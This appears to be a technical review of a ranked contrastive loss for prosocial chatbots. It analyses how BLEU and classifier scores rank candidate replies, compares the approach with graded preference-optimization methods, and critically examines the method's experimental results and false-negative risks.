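For SMN and DAM, the harder replies helped much more as a middle tier than as ordinary negatives. The same margin loss with only random negatives scored 40.3% and 42.3%, so the change of loss does not explain the difference. For the two stronger models, ranking added half a point, or about five of the 1,000 test conversations.

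The experiment supports the second premise, but it ranked replies for relevance and based the order on their source, so it needed no score. A similar order for safety might put the human reply first, the chatbot's own samples second and the output of an unsocial-reply generator last. That order would be wrong whenever the chatbot's own sample was the worst of the three, which is the case that matters most for safety training. Das and Srihari therefore score each candidate separately.

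### How the socially aware loss scores a reply

For each conversation, training goes through these steps:

1. It pools generated unsocial replies, the chatbot's own samples and, in the second stage, in-batch negatives.
2. It computes each candidate's BLEU score against the reference, the reply a person gave.
3. A classifier reads the reference and the candidate together and produces two numbers, $l_s$ for "social" and $l_u$ for "unsocial". These give the prosocial score.
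4. It multiplies the two scores and sorts the candidates by the product.
5. It applies CoNT's pairwise margin loss to the sorted candidates.

With $C_i$ for a candidate and *y* for the reference, the scores are

$$\text{Prosocial}(C_i,y) = \frac{e^{l_s}}{e^{l_s}+e^{l_u}}, \qquad o'(C_i,y) = \text{BLEU}(C_i,y)\times \text{Prosocial}(C_i,y)$$

and the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{i,j} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(z_H,z_{C_i}) - \cos(z_H,z_{C_j}) + \tau\big), \qquad i>j$$

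Here $z_H$ is the embedding of the conversation so far, and τ is a fixed margin rather than a temperature. Since $C_i$ has to be the worse reply, rank 1 must be the best and rank 12 the worst. A programmer who read "higher rank" in Das and Srihari's description as "better" would train the chatbot to prefer the worst replies.

The prosocial score is a weak measure of badness because it measures the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the reply. A mild but unmistakable insult can score 0.01, while dangerous medical advice in a friendly tone can score 0.60. The Moral Integrity Corpus has severity ratings, but Das and Srihari use them only to choose training examples for the generator.

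The second weakness is that the classifier's input does not include the remark that the candidate answers. During training, the human reference reply partly makes up for this. If the reference is "You should give the money back", the classifier can identify "Lucky you!" as the wrong response. When the finished chatbot chooses among its own replies, there is no reference, so the classifier scores the candidate alone. It therefore gives "That's a good idea" the same score whether the user plans to volunteer at a shelter or steal from one.

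The classifier was 79.2% accurate on ProsocialDialog's test set. If it were equally accurate on the candidates, it would misjudge two or three in a pool of 12.

### How ranks become weights

The loss contains no explicit weights, but adding up all the pairs creates them. In a pool of *K* candidates, the one at rank *k* is the better reply in *K* − *k* pairs and the worse reply in *k* − 1 pairs. Each pair whose loss is above zero pulls the better reply towards the conversation and pushes the worse one away with equal strength. If every pair is active, the net pull on the candidate at rank *k* is

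$$(K-k)-(k-1) = K+1-2k$$

For a pool of 12, which makes 66 pairs, the pulls are as follows:

| Rank | Pairs in which it is better | Pairs in which it is worse | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | +11 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 | 11 | −11 |

The worst reply is thus pushed down 11 times as hard as the one at rank 7, as a developer would want. Ranking also keeps the order of the replies, which a yes-or-no label loses. But the weights depend only on rank and don't reflect how much worse one reply is than another, so 12 kind replies get the same weights, from +11 to −11, as 12 replies that range from kind to threatening.

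A ranking also doesn't show where replies stop being acceptable. Suppose only three of the 12 candidates are acceptable and the ranking is perfect. The unsocial replies at ranks 4, 5 and 6 still have net pulls of +5, +3 and +1, so training initially moves them towards the conversation. This could happen often, because Das and Srihari fill the pool with what they call "negative candidates" and don't list the reference as one of them. CoNT includes the reference, which guarantees at least one good reply at or near the top. Both methods continue maximum-likelihood training on the reference alongside the contrastive loss.

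The margin determines how these weights change during training. CoNT's margin is 0.01 times the difference in rank, so replies with adjacent ranks must differ by 0.01 in cosine similarity, and the best and worst of 12 by 0.11. A fixed margin of 0.1 requires the same gap for every pair, so replies ranked 6 and 7 must be as far apart as CoNT requires for replies ten ranks apart, even if they are equally good.

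As a result, a fixed margin gradually shifts training towards pairs that are close in rank. Suppose training has put the 12 candidates in the right order, each 0.02 from the next. With a fixed margin of 0.1, all pairs five or more ranks apart have reached zero loss, including the pair made up of the best and worst replies. The 38 pairs still active are the closest in rank, which a noisy score is most likely to have put in the wrong order. The worst reply is now pushed down by 4 pairs instead of 11. With CoNT's margin, every pair would have reached zero loss.

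CoNT's margin therefore seems the better choice when scores are unreliable, but Das and Srihari do not compare the two. Lin and colleagues tried different margins for different pairs of tiers and found little improvement. The size of the margin mattered more, and the best size depended on the data. As they increased the margin, accuracy rose and then fell on Douban but kept rising on technical-support conversations. They attribute the fall to the wrong replies in Douban's test being highly relevant, so that a large margin forces apart replies of nearly equal quality.

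### When a rude reply outranks a kind one

The last premise is the weakest, and BLEU is the main reason. BLEU measures what fraction of a candidate's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference. With $p_n$ for these fractions and BP for a penalty on candidates shorter than the reference,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

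Suppose a user says they failed their driving test again, and the reference reply is "I'm sorry to hear that. You will do better next time." The table compares two candidate replies using invented scores.

| Candidate | BLEU | Prosocial score | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear that. You drive like an idiot." | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 1 |
| "What a shame! Plenty of people pass on the third try." | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 2 |

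The rude reply ranks first because its first six words match the reference. Training then moves it towards the conversation and moves the kind reply away. The invented BLEU score of 0.45 is realistic, since the formula gives 0.47 for this sentence if you ignore punctuation.

The classifier correctly scored the kind reply higher, at 4.75 times the rude reply's score. But BLEU gave the rude reply 22.5 times the kind reply's score, so the rude reply ranks first when the two scores are multiplied. It would drop to second only if its prosocial score fell below 0.042.

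Multiplication also makes the order depend on how confident the classifier tends to be. Squaring every prosocial score would lower the scores but keep them in the same order. The rude reply's product, however, would become 0.0180 and the kind reply's 0.0181, which reverses their order. Ranking by the prosocial score alone would avoid this problem.

The kind reply shares no words with the reference, so the plain formula gives it a BLEU score of zero. Any candidate that has no four-word sequence in common with the reference also scores zero, because one of the fractions is then zero. Multiplying zero by the prosocial score still gives zero, so a kind reply, a threat and an irrelevant remark would all tie. Many BLEU programs smooth the fractions to avoid exact zeros, but the order among such candidates then depends largely on tiny differences in overlap.

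Das and Srihari acknowledge that their method does not always rank an unsocial reply lower. Other ways of combining the scores would handle this example better. Averaging them gives the rude reply 0.325 and the kind one 0.485. A developer could also rank all replies classified as social above all those classified as unsocial, and use BLEU only within each group. This would prevent an insult from ranking above a kind reply because of shared wording, but the classifier's errors would matter more.

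### Why word overlap is a poor measure in conversation

Good replies to a remark in conversation can vary far more than good translations of a source text. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) cites evidence that BLEU does not correlate strongly with human judgements of replies, even with several reference replies. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) also criticises overlap measures for failing to account for the "vast space of acceptable outputs" in conversation.

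On EmpatheticDialogues, the replies of Das and Srihari's own model had a BLEU score of just under 5 out of 100, although the classifier classified most of them as casual and harmless. When ordinary good replies score this low, the candidates with high scores are mostly those that happen to use the same stock phrases as the reference.

The main evidence in BLEU's favour comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often different scores agreed with users' choices on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models.

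| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, with one reference from a weak model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, with one reference from a strong model | Over 72% |
| BLEU, with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU came close to the reward models and also worked as a training signal. When Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to maximise BLEU, its average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the smaller reward model instead gave a score of 45.9.

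These results do not transfer easily to unsocial chat. Chatbot Arena prompts often ask for facts or a particular format, so two good answers share names, numbers and headings, while two good responses to bad news may have no wording in common. The quality of the reference also mattered a great deal, and an ordinary person's casual reply may be a poor reference for judging someone else's. Das and Srihari's training has only one reference per remark. The experiment suggests that having a strong model write several different prosocial references for each remark would be an easy improvement. BLEU counts a word sequence as matching if it appears in any of them, so a kind reply would have more chances to score well.

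### Other ways to score replies

A kind reply would score well on embedding similarity even if its wording differed from the reference reply. BERTScore, which works this way, agreed with users about as often as BLEU in Chang and colleagues' test. But embeddings mainly capture subject matter, so "You should report it" and "You shouldn't report it" may get similar scores, even though safety often depends on whether a reply encourages or discourages something.

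A safety classifier needs no reference reply and scores harm directly, but it ignores quality. Ranking by prosocial score alone could place "Have a lovely day!" above a thoughtful but blunt reply to someone planning a crime. Das and Srihari use BLEU partly to guard against this.

A reward model's score reflects relevance, helpfulness and tone together, and unlike Das and Srihari's classifier, the model can take the whole conversation as input. But even the larger one in Chang and colleagues' test failed to match users' preferences more than a fifth of the time, and a reply that people generally prefer is not necessarily safe. Reward models are also slow. BLEU was up to 48 times faster than the smaller one, which matters when training has to score a dozen new candidates for every conversation. An and colleagues chose word overlap for CoNT mainly because it is fast, and even then they had to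 rewrite the calculation for graphics processors to keep it from slowing training.

People can judge severity directly, but with 12 candidates for each of 25,000 remarks and ten passes through the data, they would have to grade three million replies. Human grades are more practical for a fixed dataset or for checking an automatic score on a sample. Graders would also need clear instructions, since the workers who labelled ProsocialDialog often disagreed about whether a remark needed caution.

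Combining scores can help if their mistakes differ. Chang and colleagues put BLEU and reward model scores on the same scale and averaged them. The average matched users' judgments more often than either score alone. This supports Das and Srihari's idea of using two scores, though not their choice to multiply them.

### The case for yes-or-no labels

*Click* uses binary labels, even though its classifier can produce a score between 0 and 1, because training on continuous scores may pass on more of the classifier's biases and because human annotators usually provide only discrete labels. It also rejects similarity to a reference as a criterion, since open-ended generation often has no reference.

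Classifier bias is a reasonable concern when replies are ranked by score. Suppose a classifier gives a reply a prosocial score of 0.90, but gives the same reply 0.70 when it mentions that the speaker is gay. With a threshold of 0.50, both replies count as safe and the bias has no effect. In a ranking, the second reply falls below the first, and training pushes it away from the conversation.

A threshold is worse for harmless replies that score just below it. If the second reply scored 0.49, *Click* would label it toxic, just like a threat that scored 0.01. A loss that used the scores themselves would give the threat much more weight. Binary labels therefore protect harmless replies that score well above the threshold, while graded scores limit the damage to those that score slightly below it. The better choice depends on where the classifier makes its mistakes.

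A developer could combine the two by leaving out replies with scores near the threshold, or by using grades only among replies that are clearly unsocial. The second option avoids ranking harmless replies against each other based on the classifier's biases, but still penalizes a threat more than a tactless remark.

### Losses that use the size of the difference

Ordinary DPO also ignores how much better one reply is than another. Its gradient gives a pair more weight when the model ranks it wrongly, whether or not the mistake matters. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs of solutions to a planning problem. The solutions in the first pair differ greatly in quality, and the model gives the right order a probability of about 50%. Those in the second are nearly equal, and the model gives the right order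 a probability of 8%. The gradient weights are 0.50 and 0.92, so the trivial mistake counts almost twice as much as the important one. To correct this, the paper multiplies each pair's loss by a function of the difference in quality.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the difference inside the loss instead. With $\hat r$ for DPO's reward, their loss is

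$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-\Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\log\big(\text{score}(y_w)-\text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The offset Δ works like a margin that grows with the difference in score. At the beginning of training, both rewards are zero. With α at 1, a pair whose scores differ by *g* then has a gradient weight of

$$\sigma(\log g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

A pair's starting weight is 0.09 for a score difference of 0.1, 0.50 for a difference of 1, and 0.86 for a difference of 6, the largest possible on a seven-point scale. Ordinary DPO starts every pair at 0.50. The logarithm of the difference is negative for differences below 1, so near-ties count for less than in DPO. If the scores are probabilities from a toxicity classifier, no difference can exceed 1, and the method can only reduce a pair's weight relative to DPO.

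Amini and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, using prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset version almost halved average toxicity, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to the offset version. This sudden change suggests DPO's poor result depended on the particular settings, so the experiment is better evidence of an advantage with little data than of a large advantage in general. In a test on summaries, which used human ratings as scores, GPT-4 preferred the offset version to DPO in 48 to 62% of comparisons, depending on how randomly the models chose their words.

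Other methods use the difference as a weight. *GFRIEND* (2025) divides answers into strongly accepted, weakly accepted, weakly rejected and strongly rejected. The weight of a pair with grades $g^+$ and $g^-$ is

$$w = \log\big(1+\exp(\alpha\,|g^+-g^-|)\big)$$

If the grades are the numbers 1 to 4 and α is 1, a pair one grade apart has a weight of 1.31 and a pair three grades apart has a weight of 3.05.

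*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) compares groups of answers. It accepts the answers that score above the average for their prompt and rejects the rest. Before comparing the groups, the loss gives each answer a bonus proportional to its distance from the average, so training pushes harder against the worse rejected answers. If two rejected answers lie 0.05 and 0.45 below the average and the bonus has a coefficient of 1, the push against the worse one is initially $e^{0.40}$, or about 1.5, times as strong. This weighting raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 28.2% to 29.5% for a Mistral model and from 49.0% to 52.1% for a Llama 3 model.

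Gupta and colleagues argue that the method tolerates noisy scores because answers near the average, which a small error could move into the other group, get the smallest bonus. But because the method judges answers relative to the average, it still rejects some of them when all the answers to a prompt are good. Das and Srihari's ranking similarly pushes away the lower half of a pool even when every reply in it is harmless.

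Grades can also apply to parts of a reply. *GAW-PO* (2026) presents a version of DPO that gives each token in a rejected reply a weight between 0 and 1. Tokens get lower weights if penalising them would probably interfere with good behaviour. In "You drive like an idiot", most of the penalty could fall on "idiot".

One method with a promising name does not grade badness at all. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted CRINGE to pairs of preferred and less preferred answers. They multiply the loss by a gate that closes as the preferred answer becomes more probable than the other:

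$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b-\big(\log p(y_w \mid x)-\log p(y_l \mid x)\big)}{\tau}\right)$$

The constant *b* sets how large a lead closes the gate, and τ sets how gradually it closes. With *b* at 0 and τ at 1, the gate is 0.5 when the answers are equally probable and about 0.01 when the preferred one is 100 times as probable. The formula depends only on the model's probabilities, so it treats a threat and a tactless remark the same if they have the same probability.

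The experiments with this method still support the second premise. On AlpacaFarm, a test of following instructions, language models compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Pairwise CRINGE won 54.7% of the comparisons, while the original version, which labels one answer in each pair good and the other bad, won 47.7%. DPO won 50.2%, or 53.6% with a second round of training. The original version labels the less preferred answer bad even though it may be decent.

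All the methods that give more weight to large differences seem to contradict the advice to train on hard negatives. Zou and colleagues favour rejected replies that score almost as well as the preferred one, but weighting by the difference gives less weight to these pairs. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports a direct comparison of three models, each trained on 5,000 pairs. The table shows the share of requirements they met on SysBench, a test of following system instructions, and their scores on the first and third turns of conversations in Multi-IF, another test.

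| Difference in score within each pair | SysBench | Multi-IF, first turn | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 83.2 | 76.5 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 59.4 |

The paper's explanation is that the language model assigning the scores makes mistakes. A one-point mistake can erase or reverse the order of two replies with close scores, but it rarely does so when the scores are three points apart.

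The two kinds of advice are compatible if a hard negative is a reply to which the model assigns a high probability, and a large difference in score means that the reply is much worse. The offset loss gives the most weight to pairs that meet both conditions, since its gradient depends on the model's current ranking as well as on the scores. *AMPO* (2025) also avoids relying on scores alone. It takes the highest-scoring answer as the positive and chooses a limited set of negatives from the rest using both their scores and the distances between their embeddings, so that the set can cover different kinds of mistakes.

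A graded loss would give a large weight to the reply that cheerfully endorses keeping a shop's money only if the scorer gave that reply a low score. If the friendly tone raises the score, the gap between the reply and a good answer shrinks, and grading reduces the weight of the example the chatbot most needs in training.

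## What the tests of the socially aware loss showed

Das and Srihari tested their ranked loss on the objectionable remarks in ProsocialDialog and on ordinary chat. They mainly used T5-base, an encoder-decoder model with about 220 million parameters. They chose an encoder-decoder because, in their audit, such models had become more prosocial after fine-tuning than models without a separate encoder.

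### How the experiments worked

In the first stage of training, the model learned to answer the remarks in ProsocialDialog. In the second, a separate copy was trained on each of four datasets of casual conversation: DailyDialog, PersonaChat, EmpatheticDialogues and BlendedSkillTalk. These datasets have no rules of thumb, so a generator trained on ProsocialDialog wrote the rules. The model's input included only the last remark before its reply, not the earlier conversation. The first stage took about two hours on two graphics cards, and the second took five to seven.

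The model generated candidate replies by beam search and chose among them by probability, similarity to the context and prosocial score. Similarity and prosocial score had a combined weight of 0.4, the value that worked best on held-out ProsocialDialog conversations.

The tests used four baselines. The first was the same T5 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on the same datasets. The second was Prost, a chatbot that Kim and colleagues built by fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on ProsocialDialog. The other two, DExperts and contrastive decoding, adjust the fine-tuned T5's word probabilities as it generates text, without changing the model itself.

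DExperts uses an "expert" model trained on good answers from the Moral Integrity Corpus and an "anti-expert" trained on bad ones. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the scores that the chatbot, the expert and the anti-expert give to each possible next token, the new probabilities are

$$P = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the chatbot gives "idiot" a probability of 0.20, the expert 0.01 and the anti-expert 0.60. If α is 1 and all other words are treated as a single alternative, the probability of "idiot" falls to 0.002. Contrastive decoding has no expert and subtracts the anti-expert's scores from the chatbot's, so it would lower the probability only to 0.14.

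Das and Srihari trained the expert on answers with a "prosociality level" of at least 4 and the anti-expert on those at 1 or below. The corpus's severity scale runs the other way, with 5 as the worst, and they do not explain how they converted it. If they had reversed the two models by mistake, DExperts should have made the chatbot worse, but it reduced the most serious failures.

### Replies to objectionable remarks

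On ProsocialDialog's test set, the method reduced the share of replies that a classifier labelled "needs intervention", but more than one in five replies still received that label.

| Model | Needs intervention | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuning alone | 33.1% | 3.45 |
| Contrastive decoding | 31.8% | 4.97 |
| DExperts | 28.7% | 5.33 |
| Socially aware T5, no rule of thumb | 22.8% | 6.73 |
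| Socially aware T5, writes its own rule first | 22.4% | 6.98 |
| Socially aware T5, given the human-written rule | 21.2% | 7.63 |
| Socially aware T5, given the rule and also writes an explanation | 24.5% | 7.22 |

The three baselines in the table all received a human-written rule of thumb. The socially aware model did better even without one, so its advantage can't come from the rule. Having the model also explain its reply made the result slightly worse.

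The "needs intervention" label covers emergencies, so a classifier could also give it to a good reply such as "Please call an ambulance now". The 21.2% therefore does not mean that a fifth of the replies were harmful. Das and Srihari do not report how often the classifier gives this label to the human replies in the same test set, which would show how low a good chatbot could score.

### Replies in ordinary chat

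EmpatheticDialogues was the main test of casual conversation. The table gives the share of replies with each label other than "casual", and the last column is their total.

| Model | Needs intervention | Needs caution | Probably needs caution | Possibly needs caution | Total not casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuning alone | 6.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 34.9% |
| DExperts | 2.6% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 14.2% | 32.4% |
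| Contrastive decoding | 1.8% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 13.8% | 30.6% |
| Socially aware T5 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 13.7% |

Das and Srihari emphasise the fall from 2.6% to 0.9% in replies needing intervention, but contrastive decoding was the stronger baseline on that label, at 1.8%. The fall in the total share of replies that raised any concern is more impressive. The socially aware model more than halved it, while the two steering methods mostly moved replies from the serious labels to the milder ones.

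They compared the method only with DExperts on the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Needs intervention, DExperts | Needs intervention, socially aware T5 | Total not casual, DExperts | Total not casual, socially aware T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 2.8% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| PersonaChat | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| BlendedSkillTalk | 1.8% | 0.6% | 12.7% | 5.2% |

The totals of 5 to 6% are about the same as the classifier found in human-written casual chat, so the classifier could hardly detect any further improvement. There is still some room for improvement on EmpatheticDialogues, at 13.7%.

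The replies also became closer to the human ones. On EmpatheticDialogues, BLEU-4 rose from 3.62 with fine-tuning alone to 4.97. Perplexity, which here measures how poorly the chatbot predicts the human reply, fell from 12.31 to 7.37. Prost, with about 12 times as many parameters, had a perplexity of 8.73.

When Das and Srihari removed the prosocial score from the ranking and left only BLEU, BLEU-4 fell to 4.11. This is evidence that the model did not simply learn to fit BLEU, even though BLEU is also used to rank the candidates during training. Das and Srihari suggest that prosociality and fluency improve together because most human replies in these datasets are prosocial.

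### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. These are the results on EmpatheticDialogues:

| Version | Needs intervention | Needs caution | Probably needs caution | Possibly needs caution | Total not casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| No prosocial score when choosing a reply | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 14.0% |
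| No prosocial score in the training ranking | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| No rules of thumb | 1.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 15.4% |
| No first stage, and InfoNCE in place of the ranked loss | 1.7% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 17.3% |
| No generated unsocial replies | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.1% | 7.8% | 22.5% |

The generated unsocial replies made by far the largest difference. When the model was trained without them but with every other part of the method, including the classifier that helps choose its replies, 4.9% of its replies still needed intervention. This is the best evidence in the experiments that training on unsocial replies helps.

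The evidence for ranking replies by badness is much weaker. Removing the prosocial score from the ranking raised the share of replies labelled "needs intervention" from 0.9% to 1.6%, but lowered the share labelled "probably needs caution" from 3.7% to 2.4%. Removing it from the choice of reply at decoding had a similar effect. "Possibly needs caution" reflects a single vote of concern, so it is reasonable to leave it out. The other three problem labels then add up to 7.1% of replies for the full method, 6.8% without the score in training and 6.2% without it at decoding. Whether the score helps therefore depends on how much worse a reply labelled "needs intervention" is than one labelled "probably needs caution".

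The InfoNCE model skipped the first training stage, on ProsocialDialog, and trained only on EmpatheticDialogues, with a different contrastive loss. Das and Srihari take its worse results as proof that the socially aware loss is effective in both stages, but the missing first stage could explain them equally well. Separating the two effects would require training one model with the first stage and InfoNCE, and another with the ranked loss and no first stage.

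Surprisingly, only 1.7% of replies in that row needed intervention, even though the model had neither the first stage nor the ranked loss. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets was 6.5%. The full method improved on that by 5.6 points, and 4.8 of those points remained without the two components. Some of this improvement probably comes from the unsocial replies, if they still served as negatives for InfoNCE. Skipping ProsocialDialog may also have helped, since a model trained on it can learn to disapprove of harmless remarks. The comparison does not include a T5 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on EmpatheticDialogues alone, which would have tested this second explanation.

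The smaller differences may be partly noise. The results are averages of five runs, with no figures for how much the runs varied. Removing the prosocial score at decoding should not change perplexity, which depends on the trained model and not on how the model chooses among finished replies, but perplexity rose from 7.37 to 7.77. If Das and Srihari retrained the model for this ablation, that rise is variation between training runs, and a difference of less than one point in "needs intervention" could be variation too. The gap between 0.9% and 4.9% is less likely to be noise.

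### What human judges preferred

Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies to 200 remarks from the test sets. The table shows how often they preferred the socially aware T5, and then how often they preferred its opponent. The rest were ties.

| Question | Against Prost | Against Cosmo-3B | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prosocial | 40.4% to 17.0% | 35.2% to 23.3% | 28.9% to 33.6% |
| More engaged | 28.2% to 15.6% | 32.7% to 34.2% | 11.6% to 44.9% |
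| More respectful | 28.35% to 28.45% | 32.2% to 28.7% | 8.3% to 78.7% |
| More coherent | 23.5% to 18.2% | 39.5% to 27.2% | 17.5% to 72.3% |
| Better overall | 30.0% to 23.2% | 33.5% to 30.7% | 24.3% to 45.9% |

The model has a large advantage over Prost in prosociality, and this result does not depend on a classifier. It is also much smaller than Prost, which was trained on the same prosocial conversations. But the two were about equal on respect, and the overall preference was modest. Das and Srihari state that the differences were statistically significant, which cannot be true of 28.35% against 28.45%. If each remark counts as one vote, a sign test, which ignores ties and checks whether the remaining votes could be an even split, gives the overall result a p-value of about 0.2 against Prost and about 0.7 against Cosmo-3B. The prosociality result against Prost is clearly significant on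 the same test.

To compare replies on prosociality, judges had to say which one "better implies that the other speaker should behave prosocially, ethically, and follow social norms". This wording makes sense when someone plans to steal, but when someone has just had a bad day, it favours a reply that tells them how to behave over one that is simply kind.

GPT-4 was given the remark and a social norm and told to follow the norm in one sentence. It was only slightly ahead of the 220-million-parameter model on prosociality but far ahead on respect and coherence. The smaller model had apparently learned to express the right norm without becoming nearly as good at conversation. For example, one of its failures was a reply to someone who recommended that women use their long nails to attack people's eyes and throats. It answered that this was not a good idea and added, "Women are just as capable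 as men."

The judges also compared Prost with the version that had neither the first stage nor the ranked loss. This time they found Prost more prosocial, by 31.8% to 19.9%, and better overall, by 54.2% to 20.4%. These results don't isolate the effect of the loss. The remarks came from both EmpatheticDialogues and ProsocialDialog, and only Prost had trained on ProsocialDialog, which gave it an advantage on the remarks from that dataset.

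Agreement between judges was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.57. The socially aware models again did better in a larger study with 400 remarks from each dataset, where the judges' kappa was 0.48.

### Larger models

Das and Srihari also applied the method to two versions of Flan-T5, the larger with 11 billion parameters, and to the 3- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Cosmo. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all of the model's weights. On 500 ProsocialDialog remarks that needed intervention, all four models produced fewer replies needing intervention after training than before.

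For Flan-T5, this comparison is weak evidence about the loss, because ordinary fine-tuning on ProsocialDialog might have achieved the same result. Cosmo's result is more informative, since Cosmo had already trained on that dataset and still improved. Its reply to the person keeping a clerk's extra twenty dollars changed from "That's a good idea" to "That's a bad idea", with the same sentence about honesty after each. But Cosmo also received more training on ProsocialDialog, and no version received the same extra training with an ordinary loss.

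The tests did not cover decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder and include nearly all current chatbots. Das and Srihari think the method could be adapted to them but did not try it.

### Classifiers trained on the same data

One classifier ranked the candidates in training and helped choose the replies, and another scored the results. Both started from T5-base and were trained on ProsocialDialog, so they probably share some mistakes. For example, if both score cheerful replies as safer than they are, training will favour cheerful replies and the test will overstate their safety.

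Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured this problem in machine translation. They had a model write 20 candidate translations from English into Chinese and used COMET, a neural quality score, to choose among them. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Scores that correlate with the one used for selection were also inflated, so switching to a related score did not solve the problem. The effect was weaker when a score was used only to select training data. Most scores then showed that selection had improved the model, but they differed on which selection method was best.

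Das and Srihari used their classifier both in decoding and in the training ranking. Neither use alone explains the whole gain, since removing the classifier from decoding raised the total share of replies not classed as casual only from 13.7% to 14.0%, and removing it from the training ranking raised it to 15.2%. However, they never removed it from both at once. The reduction in unsocial replies is therefore probably real, but its size and the exact lead over DExperts and contrastive decoding are much less certain. A safety classifier trained on other data would have given a more reliable measurement.

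Das and Srihari also did not count how often the trained model lectured someone who had done nothing wrong, or how many acceptable replies it had stopped giving. BLEU compares each reply with a single reference, so it cannot detect either problem. Judges found the model more engaged than Prost, which suggests that it had not simply become evasive, but they did not compare it with a T5 model trained without negatives.

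In the casual example, the rule generator produced "It's wrong to throw up in a car" for a story about a driver throwing up. The chatbot replied, "Oh no, I'm sorry to hear that," instead of following the rule, which might have meant scolding a sick person.

### Later work

No independent group appears to have replicated these results or compared another method with the socially aware loss, although Das and Srihari published their code. The only later paper that appears to cite the work is their own *UNIWIZ* (2024), which mentions it in passing as an example of safety training with augmented data. For *UNIWIZ*, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 17,638 conversations generated with Claude 2.1, then applied DPO to 10,000 preference pairs.

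*UNIWIZ* also describes a failure that the earlier tests could not have detected, because they gave the chatbot only one remark to answer. When a user with bad intentions talked to the 11-billion-parameter Cosmo, Cosmo's replies opposed the harmful plan for the first few turns. The objections then grew weaker, and its replies eventually endorsed unsafe actions.

The more recent *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same goal differently. It fine-tunes a copy of a model on harmful answers, finds the weights that changed most, and subtracts a multiple of those changes from the original model. A second model then steers each word towards qualities such as empathy and truthfulness, in proportions the user can set. Banerjee and colleagues argue that safety should be a hard constraint, with quality improved only among the safe replies. Multiplying BLEU by a prosocial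 score does not put safety first in this way.

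## False negatives: acceptable replies treated as bad

Training on negatives assumes that they are bad, but Das and Srihari do not report how many of theirs were. A false negative is an acceptable reply that training treats as a negative. Suppose someone says their cat has died, and the negatives include "Oh no, how old was she?" Training may push this reply away from the conversation or make it less probable, even though it is kind.

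People who build safety classifiers use "false negative" for the opposite mistake. Their classifiers are meant to detect unsafe replies, so a false negative is an unsafe reply that the classifier labels as safe.

| Reply | Classifier's verdict | Name of the classifier's mistake | Effect on contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Unsafe | False positive | The reply becomes a false negative |
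| Unsafe | Safe | False negative | The reply may become a positive |

In the caption of their pipeline diagram, Das and Srihari mention "false positives" that rank higher once the classifier has scored the candidates, but the term is ambiguous. It could mean acceptable replies that started in the pool of negatives, or unsocial replies that the classifier scored too favourably.

### Where they come from

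A recorded conversation contains one reply to each remark, though many others would also have been acceptable. *PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from DailyDialog++, a dataset with several good replies to each remark. An employer tells a rejected applicant that they may not be resourceful enough to be a manager. In one good reply, the applicant asks what went wrong. In another, the applicant thanks the employer and promises to keep trying. A dataset with a single reference reply to each remark would contain only one of these, and the other could enter training as a negative.

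Replies from other conversations can also fit by chance. "I'm sorry to hear that" fits news of a failed exam, a sick dog or a lost job. Das and Srihari trained their small models on casual chat in batches of four conversations, so each conversation had at most three replies from the others. If one reply in ten would fit, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three is acceptable. With 256 conversations in a batch, the chance is 92% even if only one reply in a hundred would fit.

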